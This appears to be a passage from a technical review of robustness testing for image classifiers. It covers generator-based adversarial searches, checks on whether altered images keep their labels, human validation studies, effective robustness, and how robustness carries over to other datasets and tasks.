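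| Domain | Answers changed by HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench | HyNeA, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 100% | 82–95% | 100% | 64–98 |
| Facial attributes | 100% | 1% | 47% | 221 |
| Road scenes | 100% | – | 72% | 113 |

On ImageNet, HyNeA always made the tested model give the intended wrong answer. It needed 17 to 25 evaluations of that model on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. But HyNeA traces gradients through the denoising steps, which is slow, so Mimicry took only slightly longer per image, at 109 to 121 seconds. On facial attributes, Mimicry was about four times as fast but almost never succeeded.

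A change in the classifier's prediction is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Weissl and colleagues asked 20 people whether a sample of the generated ImageNet pictures still showed the original object. The participants said it did in 78.7% of cases for HyNeA, 46.3% for GIFTbench and 28.7% for Mimicry. HyNeA is clearly the best of the three, but about a fifth of the classifier failures it appears to find may not be failures.

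The results for faces and roads are harder to interpret because no people checked those images. If HyNeA removes a person's glasses, a classifier that stops reporting glasses is correct. Weissl and colleagues count their method's ability to add or remove attributes as a strength. The 100% rates in these two domains therefore show that HyNeA controls the classifier's answers well, but not how often those answers were wrong.

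### Searching for categories of failure

A single misclassified picture gives a developer little to act on. It is more useful to know that a detector misses stop signs partly covered by snow, since the developer can collect such pictures and retrain. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, search for whole groups like this, each with a short text description t. They define a bug as a group in which the failure rate is far above the overall rate:

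$$\Pr[\text{failure} \mid t] \gg \Pr[\text{failure}]$$

Gao and colleagues' tool, AdaVision, retrieves real pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, but they note that an image generator could supply the pictures instead. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds the closest pictures. The user marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong, and marks pictures that do not fit the description. The next query combines the description with up to three of the pictures found, preferably ones the model got wrong, so the search moves towards similar pictures. The language model GPT-3 then suggests new descriptions, based on those that have produced many failures.

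In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain CLIP search. Twelve of them found at least two distinct bugs with AdaVision, compared with one using the plain search. For example, ViT-H tended to predict "microwave" for images of kitchen countertops and "cauldron" for images of witch's hats. Both errors come from objects that often appear together, and small pixel changes would not have revealed them.

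Unlike a single image, a group also lets the tester predict that the model will often fail on new pictures matching the group's description. Checking this prediction requires fresh pictures from the group, because the search deliberately looks for failures. Gao and colleagues used unseen pictures to check their repairs. After further training on the failures, ViT-H's accuracy on unseen pictures from the discovered groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. On five other ImageNet test sets, accuracy on the classes concerned rose from 78.0% to 84.0%, so the benefit extended beyond the pictures used in training.

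The search can also be automated. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Wiles and colleagues that groups a model's errors on an existing test set, writes a caption for each group and uses a text-to-image model to generate more images from the caption. They report that the bugs found by users of their own method had failure rates orders of magnitude higher than those found by the automated one. Automatic grouping can put together a few errors that have nothing important in common, and a person can reject such groups.

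*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failures in models that answer questions about images. Jain and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a questioner on 1,000 photographs. The questioner earns a reward when it asks a valid question that the tested model answers wrongly. The reward is larger if the question differs from earlier successful ones, because the questioner could otherwise keep exploiting one weakness. As training continued, it asked about finer details and combinations of skills. Jain and colleagues then sort the failures by the skills the questions require.

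This search changes the questions but not the photographs, so it doesn't transfer directly to a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Its reward for variety would still be useful for testing such a classifier. Its automatic judgement of errors is less reliable, since the model that judged the final results matched human judgement on only 75% of the answers.

Whether to search for groups of images or single images depends on the purpose. A group with a 30% failure rate matters to a developer whose users often photograph such scenes. An attacker needs only one image that the classifier gets wrong, and gains little from knowing the group's failure rate.

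### What the generator adds and leaves out

A tester can measure a generator's own errors by generating pictures without the attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues did this and found that some class names are ambiguous, such as "drake", which can mean a duck or a dragon. They kept only names for which a ResNet-50 classified the generated picture correctly, which left 466 of the 1,000. Even then, the network was right on only 72% of newly generated pictures, so more than a quarter of the errors in an attack on these classes could have nothing to do with the attack. The filter also removes classes on which the ResNet-50 is weak, which a robustness test should include. Newer generators follow prompts better than early versions of Stable Diffusion, so their baseline error is probably lower, but an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline.

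A search that uses a generator can't find errors on images that the generator can't produce. Weissl and colleagues had to leave Mimicry out of the road tests because it had no suitable generator for them. A generator trained on few images of overturned lorries may generate them badly or not at all, and then a search that finds no errors on them isn't evidence that the classifier recognises them. Retrieval from a large collection avoids badly generated images, but it can only find scenes that somebody photographed and put online. Neither approach provides a formal guarantee of robustness.

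Computing time varies widely between methods. Zhang and colleagues needed 14.6 hours on one graphics processor to test a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, or about a second per image if they used all 50,000 validation images. Restricting the search to the 0.7% of latent dimensions that mattered most for style reduced this to 11.4 hours. At 103 seconds per image, NatADiff would need about 60 days on one processor to generate 50,000 images, while AutoAttack would need less than ten hours to attack as many.

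## Checking that a generated image still has the right label

Testers assume that very small pixel changes don't alter what an image shows. But a search through an image generator can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, and a classifier that then labels it "cat" is correct. The more the search can change an image, the more likely an apparent error is really a change in the image's content.

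Even a few altered images that no longer show the original class can distort a result, because nearly all of them are counted as errors. Suppose there are 50 of them among 1,000 altered images. If the classifier labels those 50 correctly and gets 10% of the other 950 wrong, a tester who assumes that no label has changed will count 145 errors, about a third of them false. Searching for images that the classifier no longer gives the original label makes this worse, because the search can succeed by changing what the image shows.

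A new input has no recorded right answer, which software testers call the oracle problem. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) distinguishes validity from label preservation. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's list, and it preserves its label if that label is the original one. For example, a handwritten 5 that a search has turned into a clear 1 is valid but does not preserve its label.

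| Check | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation limit | One subtraction per image | Rules out most realistic changes, and some small changes still alter the content |
| Automatic validity check | One extra network, trained once | Rejects unfamiliar images and ignores which label is right |
| Vote of other models | A few extra model runs per image | Discards errors that the voters share |
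| Human labels | About 25 cents per image for ten answers | Too slow to use at every step of a search, and people disagree about unclear images |

The price of human labels is an estimate from Reznik and colleagues, who paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes.

No automatic check can be perfect unless somebody has already solved the classification task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) proves this for distance measures. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a tester could label any new image by comparing it with one labelled example per class and choosing the nearest. A program that reliably decided whether an image shows a given class would also solve the task, since a tester could run it for every class.

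### Small limits that still change the content

*RobustBench*'s leading CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which also tested whether changes of up to 8/255 preserve an image's correct label. After AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those images. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

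By that rule, 727 of the images were invalid. On 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The others showed no clear object. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, so they would have averaged only 90.46% even if they had labelled every other test image correctly. To score 100% on this test, a classifier would have to give the original label to images in which people see something else.

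Three raters from one team are a small sample, and some of these tiny images were hard to recognise before the attack. The team also examined only the images that the network got wrong, so its correction could only raise the score. The team proposes removing the invalid images from the benchmark, but an attack changes the same photograph differently for each network, so a list made with one network may not suit another. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives the basic finding some support, reporting that changes within 8/255 that fooled a different robust classifier often affected human perception in a similar way.

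### Models that ignore changes people see

If an attack changes what an image shows and the network keeps its original answer, a standard evaluation counts that answer as correct even though it is now wrong. The extreme case is a classifier that answers "cat" to every image. It is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10, but no search can change its answer, so it would score 100% on the measure that Zhang and colleagues use for their VQGAN search, which divides accuracy on altered images by clean accuracy.

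Tramèr and colleagues looked for such errors on MNIST, where researchers had trained networks to resist very large pixel changes. For each of 100 test digits, they found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within a set limit on pixel changes. One team member also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty raters then labelled the altered digits. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

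One of the tested networks came with a proof that its accuracy was at least 87% under any change of that size. The network kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even when people's answer changes, and in those cases the network is wrong.

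Training for robustness made the problem worse. On the digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did. This comparison used at most a few dozen digits, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across a series of networks trained against increasingly large changes.

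Ordinary test images do not reveal the fault, because a dataset can contain clues that are stable but irrelevant. MNIST's digits are centred and upright, which makes the number of bright pixels a fairly good sign of an 8. That clue still works after changes of up to 0.4, so a network can rely on it and do well on the test set. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought networks' labels closer to people's, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

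In 2020 nobody could train comparably robust networks on natural images, but Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear when that became possible. The 2024 CIFAR-10 study suggests their concern was justified. For some photographs, a change of 8/255 is enough to alter the correct label, and training a network to ignore every change of that size would mean training it to ignore some visible changes.

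Other researchers search for this fault directly by making large changes to images that leave a model's answer the same. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), these images transfer between networks much less well than ordinary adversarial examples. A tester would therefore need to repeat the search for each network.

### How often test generators lose the label

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators against one classifier each for MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN (small photographs of house-number digits). The classifiers appeared to misclassify every generated image. Riccio and Tonella then had 220 Mechanical Turk workers label the images, with two workers per image. The table covers only the images that both workers judged valid or both judged invalid, and "label kept" is the share of valid images that kept their label.

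| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (lighting and patches) | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz (pixel noise) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad (latent codes) | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations (inside a generator) | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
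| DeepJanus (digit outlines) | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Sinvad's images of house numbers (SVHN) show most clearly that a realistic image can have the wrong label. Nine in ten looked like real house numbers, but most of these showed a different number from the one Sinvad started with. Multiplying the share of valid images by the share of those that kept their label leaves only about 8% genuine errors. Even DLFuzz, which makes slight pixel changes, kept the label on only half of its valid SVHN images. SVHN images are small and often unclear, and the two workers agreed on validity for only 68–76% of them. The study also used a single class per dataset (the digit 5, or pizza) and only 20 ImageNet images per generator, so the ImageNet columns are rough.

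If the images are not checked, a test generator that produces invalid images can appear to be the best. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared Sinvad with three other test generators. On ImageNet, Sinvad had a 100% success rate because it produced invalid images, some of them plain black. The others found errors for 32–43% of the original images. Sinvad used an image generator in this study that was too simple for ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella ran Sinvad with BigGAN, a much stronger image generator, and still found only 60% of its images valid.

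Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that generators that find more errors tend to produce less natural images. Their ImageNet results fit this, but on MNIST the generator with the highest success rate, AdvGAN at 99.1%, also had the best naturalness score. That score, LPIPS, uses a neural network's features to measure how far an image is from its original, so even a flawless photograph of a different dog would score badly.

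One remedy is to keep the search near the generator's most typical images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) did this on MNIST and raised the share of images that people accepted from 44% to 80%. The evidence is thin, since only two people judged the images and the 44% is 11 images out of 25. The restriction also excludes some of the unusual images that a robustness test is meant to find.

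*DILLEMA* (2025) alters photographs with a diffusion model and a language model. Crowd workers checked 300 of its ImageNet images and found that only one had lost its label. But the 300 were a random sample of everything the method generated, whether or not it fooled the classifier. If 30 of them did, the one bad image was probably among those 30, and about 3% of the classifier's apparent errors would be false.

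### Automatic validity checks

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the classifier, so if it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the check rejects it. The two checks accepted 84% of the generated images and matched people's judgement of validity in 78% of cases.

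The checks made mistakes in both directions, which that average doesn't show. On MNIST, both checks rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's digits, mostly because the background was no longer pure black, although people could read the digits. On SVHN, they rejected almost all of DeepJanus's crisp black-and-white digits, 61% of which people found valid. On ImageNet, they accepted every image from every generator, including the ones that people saw as a jumble of parts. Their 87% agreement with people on ImageNet is therefore just the share of images that people found valid.

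A filter of this kind can discard the most useful images, because a robustness test looks for images unlike the training data. The filter also doesn't check whether the label is still right. Both checks accepted all of the house-number images that Sinvad generated.

### Why a vote of other models is circular

A vote, like the one that stops Zhang and colleagues' search, does check the label, but the voters may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

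Suppose 100 generated images all still show the right class, the tested model gets 40 of them wrong, and the vote gets 20 wrong. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the vote removes about 8 images the model got wrong and 12 it got right, so the measured error rate is still 32 out of 80, or 40%. If the model also got all 20 of the removed images wrong, the measured rate drops to 20 out of 80, or 25%. In practice the measured rate is probably between the two, since networks share many weaknesses.

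The test also cannot show that a model is better than the voters. A model that always agreed with the majority would score 100%, even if it shared their mistakes, while a better model would lose marks wherever the voters failed to notice that the content had changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test is "scoped by the power of the oracle".

A trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the judge's own errors can distort the robustness score. They used nine broad ImageNet classes, with CLIP as the example judge and large search steps. The check blocked 52% of the primate images, compared with 4–23% in the other classes. The tested ResNet-18 scored 62.2% on the remaining primate images and 30.3% overall. Zhang and colleagues think CLIP recognises only the easy primate images, so the check removes the hard ones from the test. With steps a hundredth of the size, the check blocked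 nothing outright and the primate score fell to 27.1%. Small steps are clearly better, but the judge still determines where each search stops.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that models trained on many datasets give steadier judgments than any one dataset. The argument assumes that the datasets' biases are independent and average to zero, so it doesn't cover errors that all the voting models share.

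### What human checks can establish

Human judgment is the standard for every other check, but the samples are often tiny. Weissl and colleagues showed their raters only 20 images from their own method, HyNeA, and four from GIFTbench, so GIFTbench's 46.3% for label preservation could easily have been very different. The raters' agreement was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If a change follows a fixed recipe, people can check the recipe once. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people classified pictures covered by a geometric mask that had been especially effective against some models. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level, though they had only ten classes to choose from and no time limit. If a search changes each image differently, people need to check the resulting images, but a random sample of the apparent errors is enough.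 If the search finds 200 apparent errors and people confirm 60 of 80 sampled at random, about 150 are genuine, with a margin of roughly 20 either way.

### Pictures that split robust networks

Reznik and colleagues use images on which two robust networks disagree. These images were not made by altering labelled images, so there is no original label to check. At least one of the networks must be wrong about each image, and people decide afterwards which.

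The four networks were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, and the eight classes included lion, race car and container ship. For two networks and two classes A and B, the search works as follows:

1. Describe a picture by 130 numbers, of which 128 are noise values for BigGAN and two set the mixture of A and B.
2. Draw 22 such lists from a normal distribution and generate a picture from each.
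3. Score each picture by −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B), where p₁(A) is the first network's probability for A and p₂(B) the second network's probability for B.
4. Shift and reshape the distribution towards the lists with the lowest scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

This optimiser, CMA-ES, needs only the networks' output probabilities, so hiding a network's gradient gives it no advantage. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most divisive pictures for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, 1,008 in all. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each picture by choosing between A and B and saying how sure they were.

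On the pictures made to target them, the networks matched 48.6–51.3% of people's choices, while the majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0–86.8%. Reznik and colleagues conclude that the networks' category boundaries still differ markedly from people's.

The networks' figures support that conclusion less than they seem to, because their average had to be 50%. The same is true for any subset of the pictures, so the networks' scores of 45.3% to 54.5% on pictures where all ten people agreed add little evidence. Two far better networks could get the same result. If each matched people on 99.9% of ordinary pictures but they made different mistakes, the search would collect the rare pictures on which they differ, and each might be right on about half of those.

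Reznik and colleagues reply that no single network had to score 50%. When they simulated participants who shared one network's preferences, that network scored 85.5–87.9%. This is a fair point, and it makes the spread between the networks informative. If one network were much closer to people than the others, it would have scored higher and pushed the others below 50%. None did, and in direct comparisons between two networks, people's choices never significantly favored either one. But these results provide little evidence about how far all four networks are from people.

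The 17 uninvolved networks provide better evidence because nothing forced their average result. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Individual networks ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' average margin above chance was a little over half of people's. Networks with higher robust accuracy agreed with people no more often than the rest.

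The pictures were unusually difficult, and participants had to choose A or B even if they saw neither. Still, a tester who relies on model votes has reason to worry, because one of the 17 models is the adversarially trained ConvNeXt that votes in Zhang and colleagues' search. On these pictures it matched individual people at most 73.2% of the time, even with only two labels to choose from.

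## Whether robustness carries over to other perturbations, datasets and tasks

A search measures a classifier's robustness to one perturbation set, on one source of images and for one task. Developers often reuse the network elsewhere, for example by turning an ImageNet classifier into a detector that draws boxes around cars. Three claims about what carries over are easy to confuse:

- A network that resists changes in one setting also resists them in another.
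- A network trained for robustness adapts better to a new task, as measured by ordinary accuracy on unmodified images.
- The networks that rank highest for robustness in one setting also rank highest in another.

Suppose three networks have robust accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% on ImageNet, and 20%, 25% and 30% on photographs from another source. The ranking carries over, but each network's robust accuracy is halved. Neither set of figures measures how well the networks classify unmodified images.

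### From one kind of change to another

A network adversarially trained against one kind of attack may not resist other kinds. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, a few months before they published the ImageNet-UA attacks. They used 32 attacks, made up of six or seven sizes each of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 pixel changes, changes to the values that JPEG compression stores, and elastic distortion. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each attack on 100 ImageNet classes, then ran every attack on every network.

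Kang and colleagues found that training against large elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against distortions of that size, but lowered it against all the other kinds of change. Training against smaller distortions did not cause this harm, so a test at one size could have missed it. They also found that ℓ2 training transferred better than the more common ℓ∞ training. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate under everything else.

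The transfer is probably poor partly because the perturbation sets barely overlap. Elastic distortion only rearranges colours already in the picture, while an ℓ∞ attack adds a faint pattern that no rearrangement could produce. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by far more than the usual ℓ∞ limits allow. This would explain why elastic training doesn't improve robustness to pixel changes, but not why it reduces it.

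The accuracies are probably too high, because each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing an error of any kind. Kang and colleagues also doubted that their elastic attack, even with 100 steps, had found the worst distortions. Neither problem would easily explain why accuracy against the other attacks fell.

Robustness to attacks doesn't reliably carry over to corruptions either. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested four ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 limits of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. Networks trained with larger limits tended to do worse on both clean ImageNet images and ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training hurt a CIFAR-10 network's performance under severe contrast changes.

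Newer tests cover more kinds of change. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks against ℓ∞ attacks and tests them on 23 perturbation types across six datasets. But 12 of these types are AutoAttack's four attacks, each run under three norms. Under a given norm, all four attacks search the same perturbation set, so the 12 types cover only three kinds of change.

### Effective robustness

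Comparing robustness across datasets requires some way to allow for ordinary accuracy. A more accurate classifier usually does better on new photographs too, even if nobody trained it for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure called effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

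Here β(a) is the expected accuracy on the shifted test set of an ordinary network with standard accuracy a. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line to 78 ordinary ImageNet networks, after rescaling each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)). A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

The unscaled line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 gives a rough example. On this line, new accuracy is 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a network with 80% on ImageNet should get 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If a training method lowers these scores to 70% and 60%, the network is worse on both test sets, but its effective robustness rises from 0 to 2.5 points because the line predicts 57.5% for a network with 70% on ImageNet. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which is −8.6 points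 here.

Whether a method appears to improve robustness can depend on the measure used. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) instead divides average accuracy under shift by standard accuracy. In the example, that ratio is about 86% both before and after the change in training, so by that measure the method has no effect.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, including 86 with training or design features meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. They used seven natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four sets of video frames. In two of the video tests, a network is scored as wrong if it misclassifies any frame in a 20-frame stretch, so these are worst-case tests on natural images. The table shows some of the results, including those on ImageNet-R, which Taori and colleagues analysed separately.

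| Test | Networks | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images | 1.1 points | – |
| Worst video frame, first set | Adversarially trained (average) | 6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Worst video frame, second set | Adversarially trained (average) | 4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | DeepAugment with AugMix | 11.2 points | – |
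| ImageNet-R | Adversarially trained, with feature denoising | 22.7 points | 5.7 points |

On video, adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy between a single frame and the worst nearby frame than the line predicts. But their single-frame accuracy is lower to begin with, and on average their accuracy on the worst nearby frame is still below that of comparable networks with ordinary training.

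Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to synthetic changes, which modify existing images, was weakly related at best to effective robustness on new photographs. Among networks with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to ℓp attacks. They report similar conclusions for the other natural shifts. Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but training on brightness changes or blur did not give networks substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

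Such a correlation would be hard to detect on ImageNetV2. The most robust of the accurate networks were only about two points above the line, and 10,000 images leave a sampling margin of about one point, so there was little variation to predict. On ImageNet-R, where some networks were more than 20 points above the line, both adversarial training and augmentation helped. A good score on synthetic tests therefore does not seem to replace testing on new photographs, but the results don't show that training on synthetic changes never helps with natural ones.

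Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on the standard test set. In a separate experiment, cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left networks on the line.

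Web-trained models such as DINOv3 score much higher on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R than the networks of 2020, so earlier estimates of the benefit from more data are now out of date. The higher scores are consistent with the finding that more data helps, but they show effective robustness only if they exceed what the models' accuracy on the standard test set predicts.

Later papers also question whether accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data for every shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which one falls as the other rises. Taori and colleagues had already found a different pattern on ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter that dataset scored close to chance. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

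*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a network's advantage at one strength of shift can disappear when the shift is only slightly stronger, and that this also happens with large pretrained models. Rankings under attack similarly change with ε.

### Robust accuracy on shifted images

Effective robustness concerns accuracy on new, unattacked photographs. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that resist attacks on familiar images also resist attacks on unfamiliar ones. They combined attacks with 23 dataset shifts and also tested six kinds of attack not used in training. Their study is the largest of those discussed here on this question, with 706 robust networks and about 60,700 evaluations.

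Robust accuracy fell severely under the shifts. But networks with higher robust accuracy on the original images also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the shifted ones, and under many shifts the relationship was nearly linear. Rankings therefore carried over much better than robust accuracy itself, as in the example with three networks.

RobustBench reported such a linear relationship for only three shifts on CIFAR-10, using 39 networks of two related architectures. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that one found in such a narrow setting is neither surprising nor reliable for prediction. They collected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with many architectures and training methods.

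This is compatible with Taori and colleagues' findings. *OODRobustBench* compares robust accuracies directly, so networks that are good at everything contribute to the correlation, whereas Taori and colleagues first remove the part that ordinary accuracy predicts and compare what is left. A strong correlation across 706 networks helps rule out weak ones, but it doesn't guarantee the order of the best few. If the networks' accuracies range from 20% to 70%, errors of two points hardly affect the correlation but could reorder many neighbours on a leaderboard.

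### Better ordinary accuracy after adversarial training

To reuse an ImageNet classifier for a new task, developers usually keep its backbone (the layers that turn an image into a list of features) and replace its last layer with a new "head". They can freeze the backbone and train only the head, or fine-tune the whole network. If the head is a single linear layer, training only the head is called linear probing.

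For each of 12 image-classification datasets, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the accuracy of the best adversarially trained network with that of the best ordinary one on unmodified images.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary backbone | Adversarially trained backbone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frozen | 81.29% | 95.50% |
| CIFAR-100, frozen | 60.08% | 81.16% |
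| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 86.20% | 89.22% |

With frozen backbones, the adversarially trained networks had the higher average on all 12 datasets, though some differences were tiny. After full fine-tuning, they were ahead on nine, behind on two and tied on one. They were also better starting points for object detection.

This is surprising because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness affect transfer separately. Among networks adversarially trained with the same ℓ2 limit of 3, those more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10. The R² was 0.97, compared with 0.79 for ordinary networks.

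The best perturbation size for adversarial training was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth of that for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect this is because a network trained to ignore larger changes may also ignore fine detail, such as the small differences between two kinds of aircraft. CIFAR images have little fine detail. When they shrank every dataset's images to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the datasets' accuracy curves became much more alike, which supports this explanation.

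These results support the claim that robust training can improve ordinary accuracy on a new task. They do not show that robustness itself transfers, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that it does. A network with 98.70% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images can still fail under attack.

### Corruptions in detection and segmentation

Yamada and Otani tested whether robustness to corruptions carries over to other tasks. They used object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and semantic segmentation on ADE20K, where the network labels every pixel. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). If a true region and a predicted region each have 100 pixels and their intersection is 80 pixels, their union is 120 pixels and the score is 80/120, or 67%. Detection is scored by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more of the objects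 and falls when it produces false or badly placed boxes.

They compared four backbones. Three were ResNet-50 networks: one with ordinary training, one with ANT and one with DeepAugment and AugMix. The fourth was Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size without special robustness training. They applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the test images of each task, and measured the share of its clean score that each system lost:

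$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean score over the 15 corruptions}}{\text{score on clean images}}$$

The table gives the drops with frozen backbones. Yamada and Otani list them by corruption group. In the columns for all 15 corruptions, each group is weighted by the number of corruptions in it.

| Backbone | Detection, noise | Detection, weather | Detection, all 15 | Segmentation, noise | Segmentation, weather | Segmentation, all 15 |
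|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 17.6% | 29.3% | 49.0% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| ANT | 21.9% | 16.2% | 23.9% | 17.8% | 25.6% | 20.1% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 16.4% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| Swin-T | 18.0% | 10.1% | 21.3% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 17.2% |

Much of the benefit of robust training carries over when the backbone is frozen. DeepAugment with AugMix reduces the performance drop by more than a third on both tasks. ANT, which trains on noise, helps greatly with noise but hardly at all with weather, so how much carries over depends on the type of corruption.

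Freezing is uncommon in practice because full fine-tuning usually gives better clean scores. When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned all the weights, DeepAugment with AugMix, the most robust of the four networks on ImageNet-C, was not the most robust on any of the three new tasks. In detection and segmentation, the two robust ResNets still had smaller drops than the ordinary one, but Swin-T now had the smallest. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 became the most robust of the four.

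Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture provides more transferable robustness than special training does because, they argue, fine-tuning can overwrite weights but leaves the architecture intact. However, the comparison with Swin-T does not isolate architecture, since developers usually also train transformers with stronger augmentation, which may explain part of the advantage. Yamada and Otani acknowledge that they compared only two design families. Larger Swin networks generally had smaller drops, but the largest needed pretraining on a bigger version of ImageNet to beat the middle-sized one.

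The ranking changed even more clearly among Yamada and Otani's four adversarially trained networks. The one with the smallest training limit, 0.1, was the best on ImageNet-C but had the largest drop after fine-tuning for detection or segmentation. Yamada and Otani take this as evidence that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer. The results are more mixed, since the networks with stronger adversarial training kept a larger share of their clean scores on the new tasks, although those scores were lower to begin with.

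### Attacks on self-supervised backbones

Many current backbones come from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven such ResNet-50 backbones with one trained on labelled images. They attacked classifiers, segmentation systems and detectors built on each. The table shows how much of their clean score three of these backbones lost under attack. The detection results are for INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs.

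| Test | MoCoV3 | SwAV | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46% | 57% | 55% |
| Other classification datasets, frozen | 51% | 60% | 60% |
| Segmentation, frozen | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Detection, frozen | 79% | 76% | 79% |
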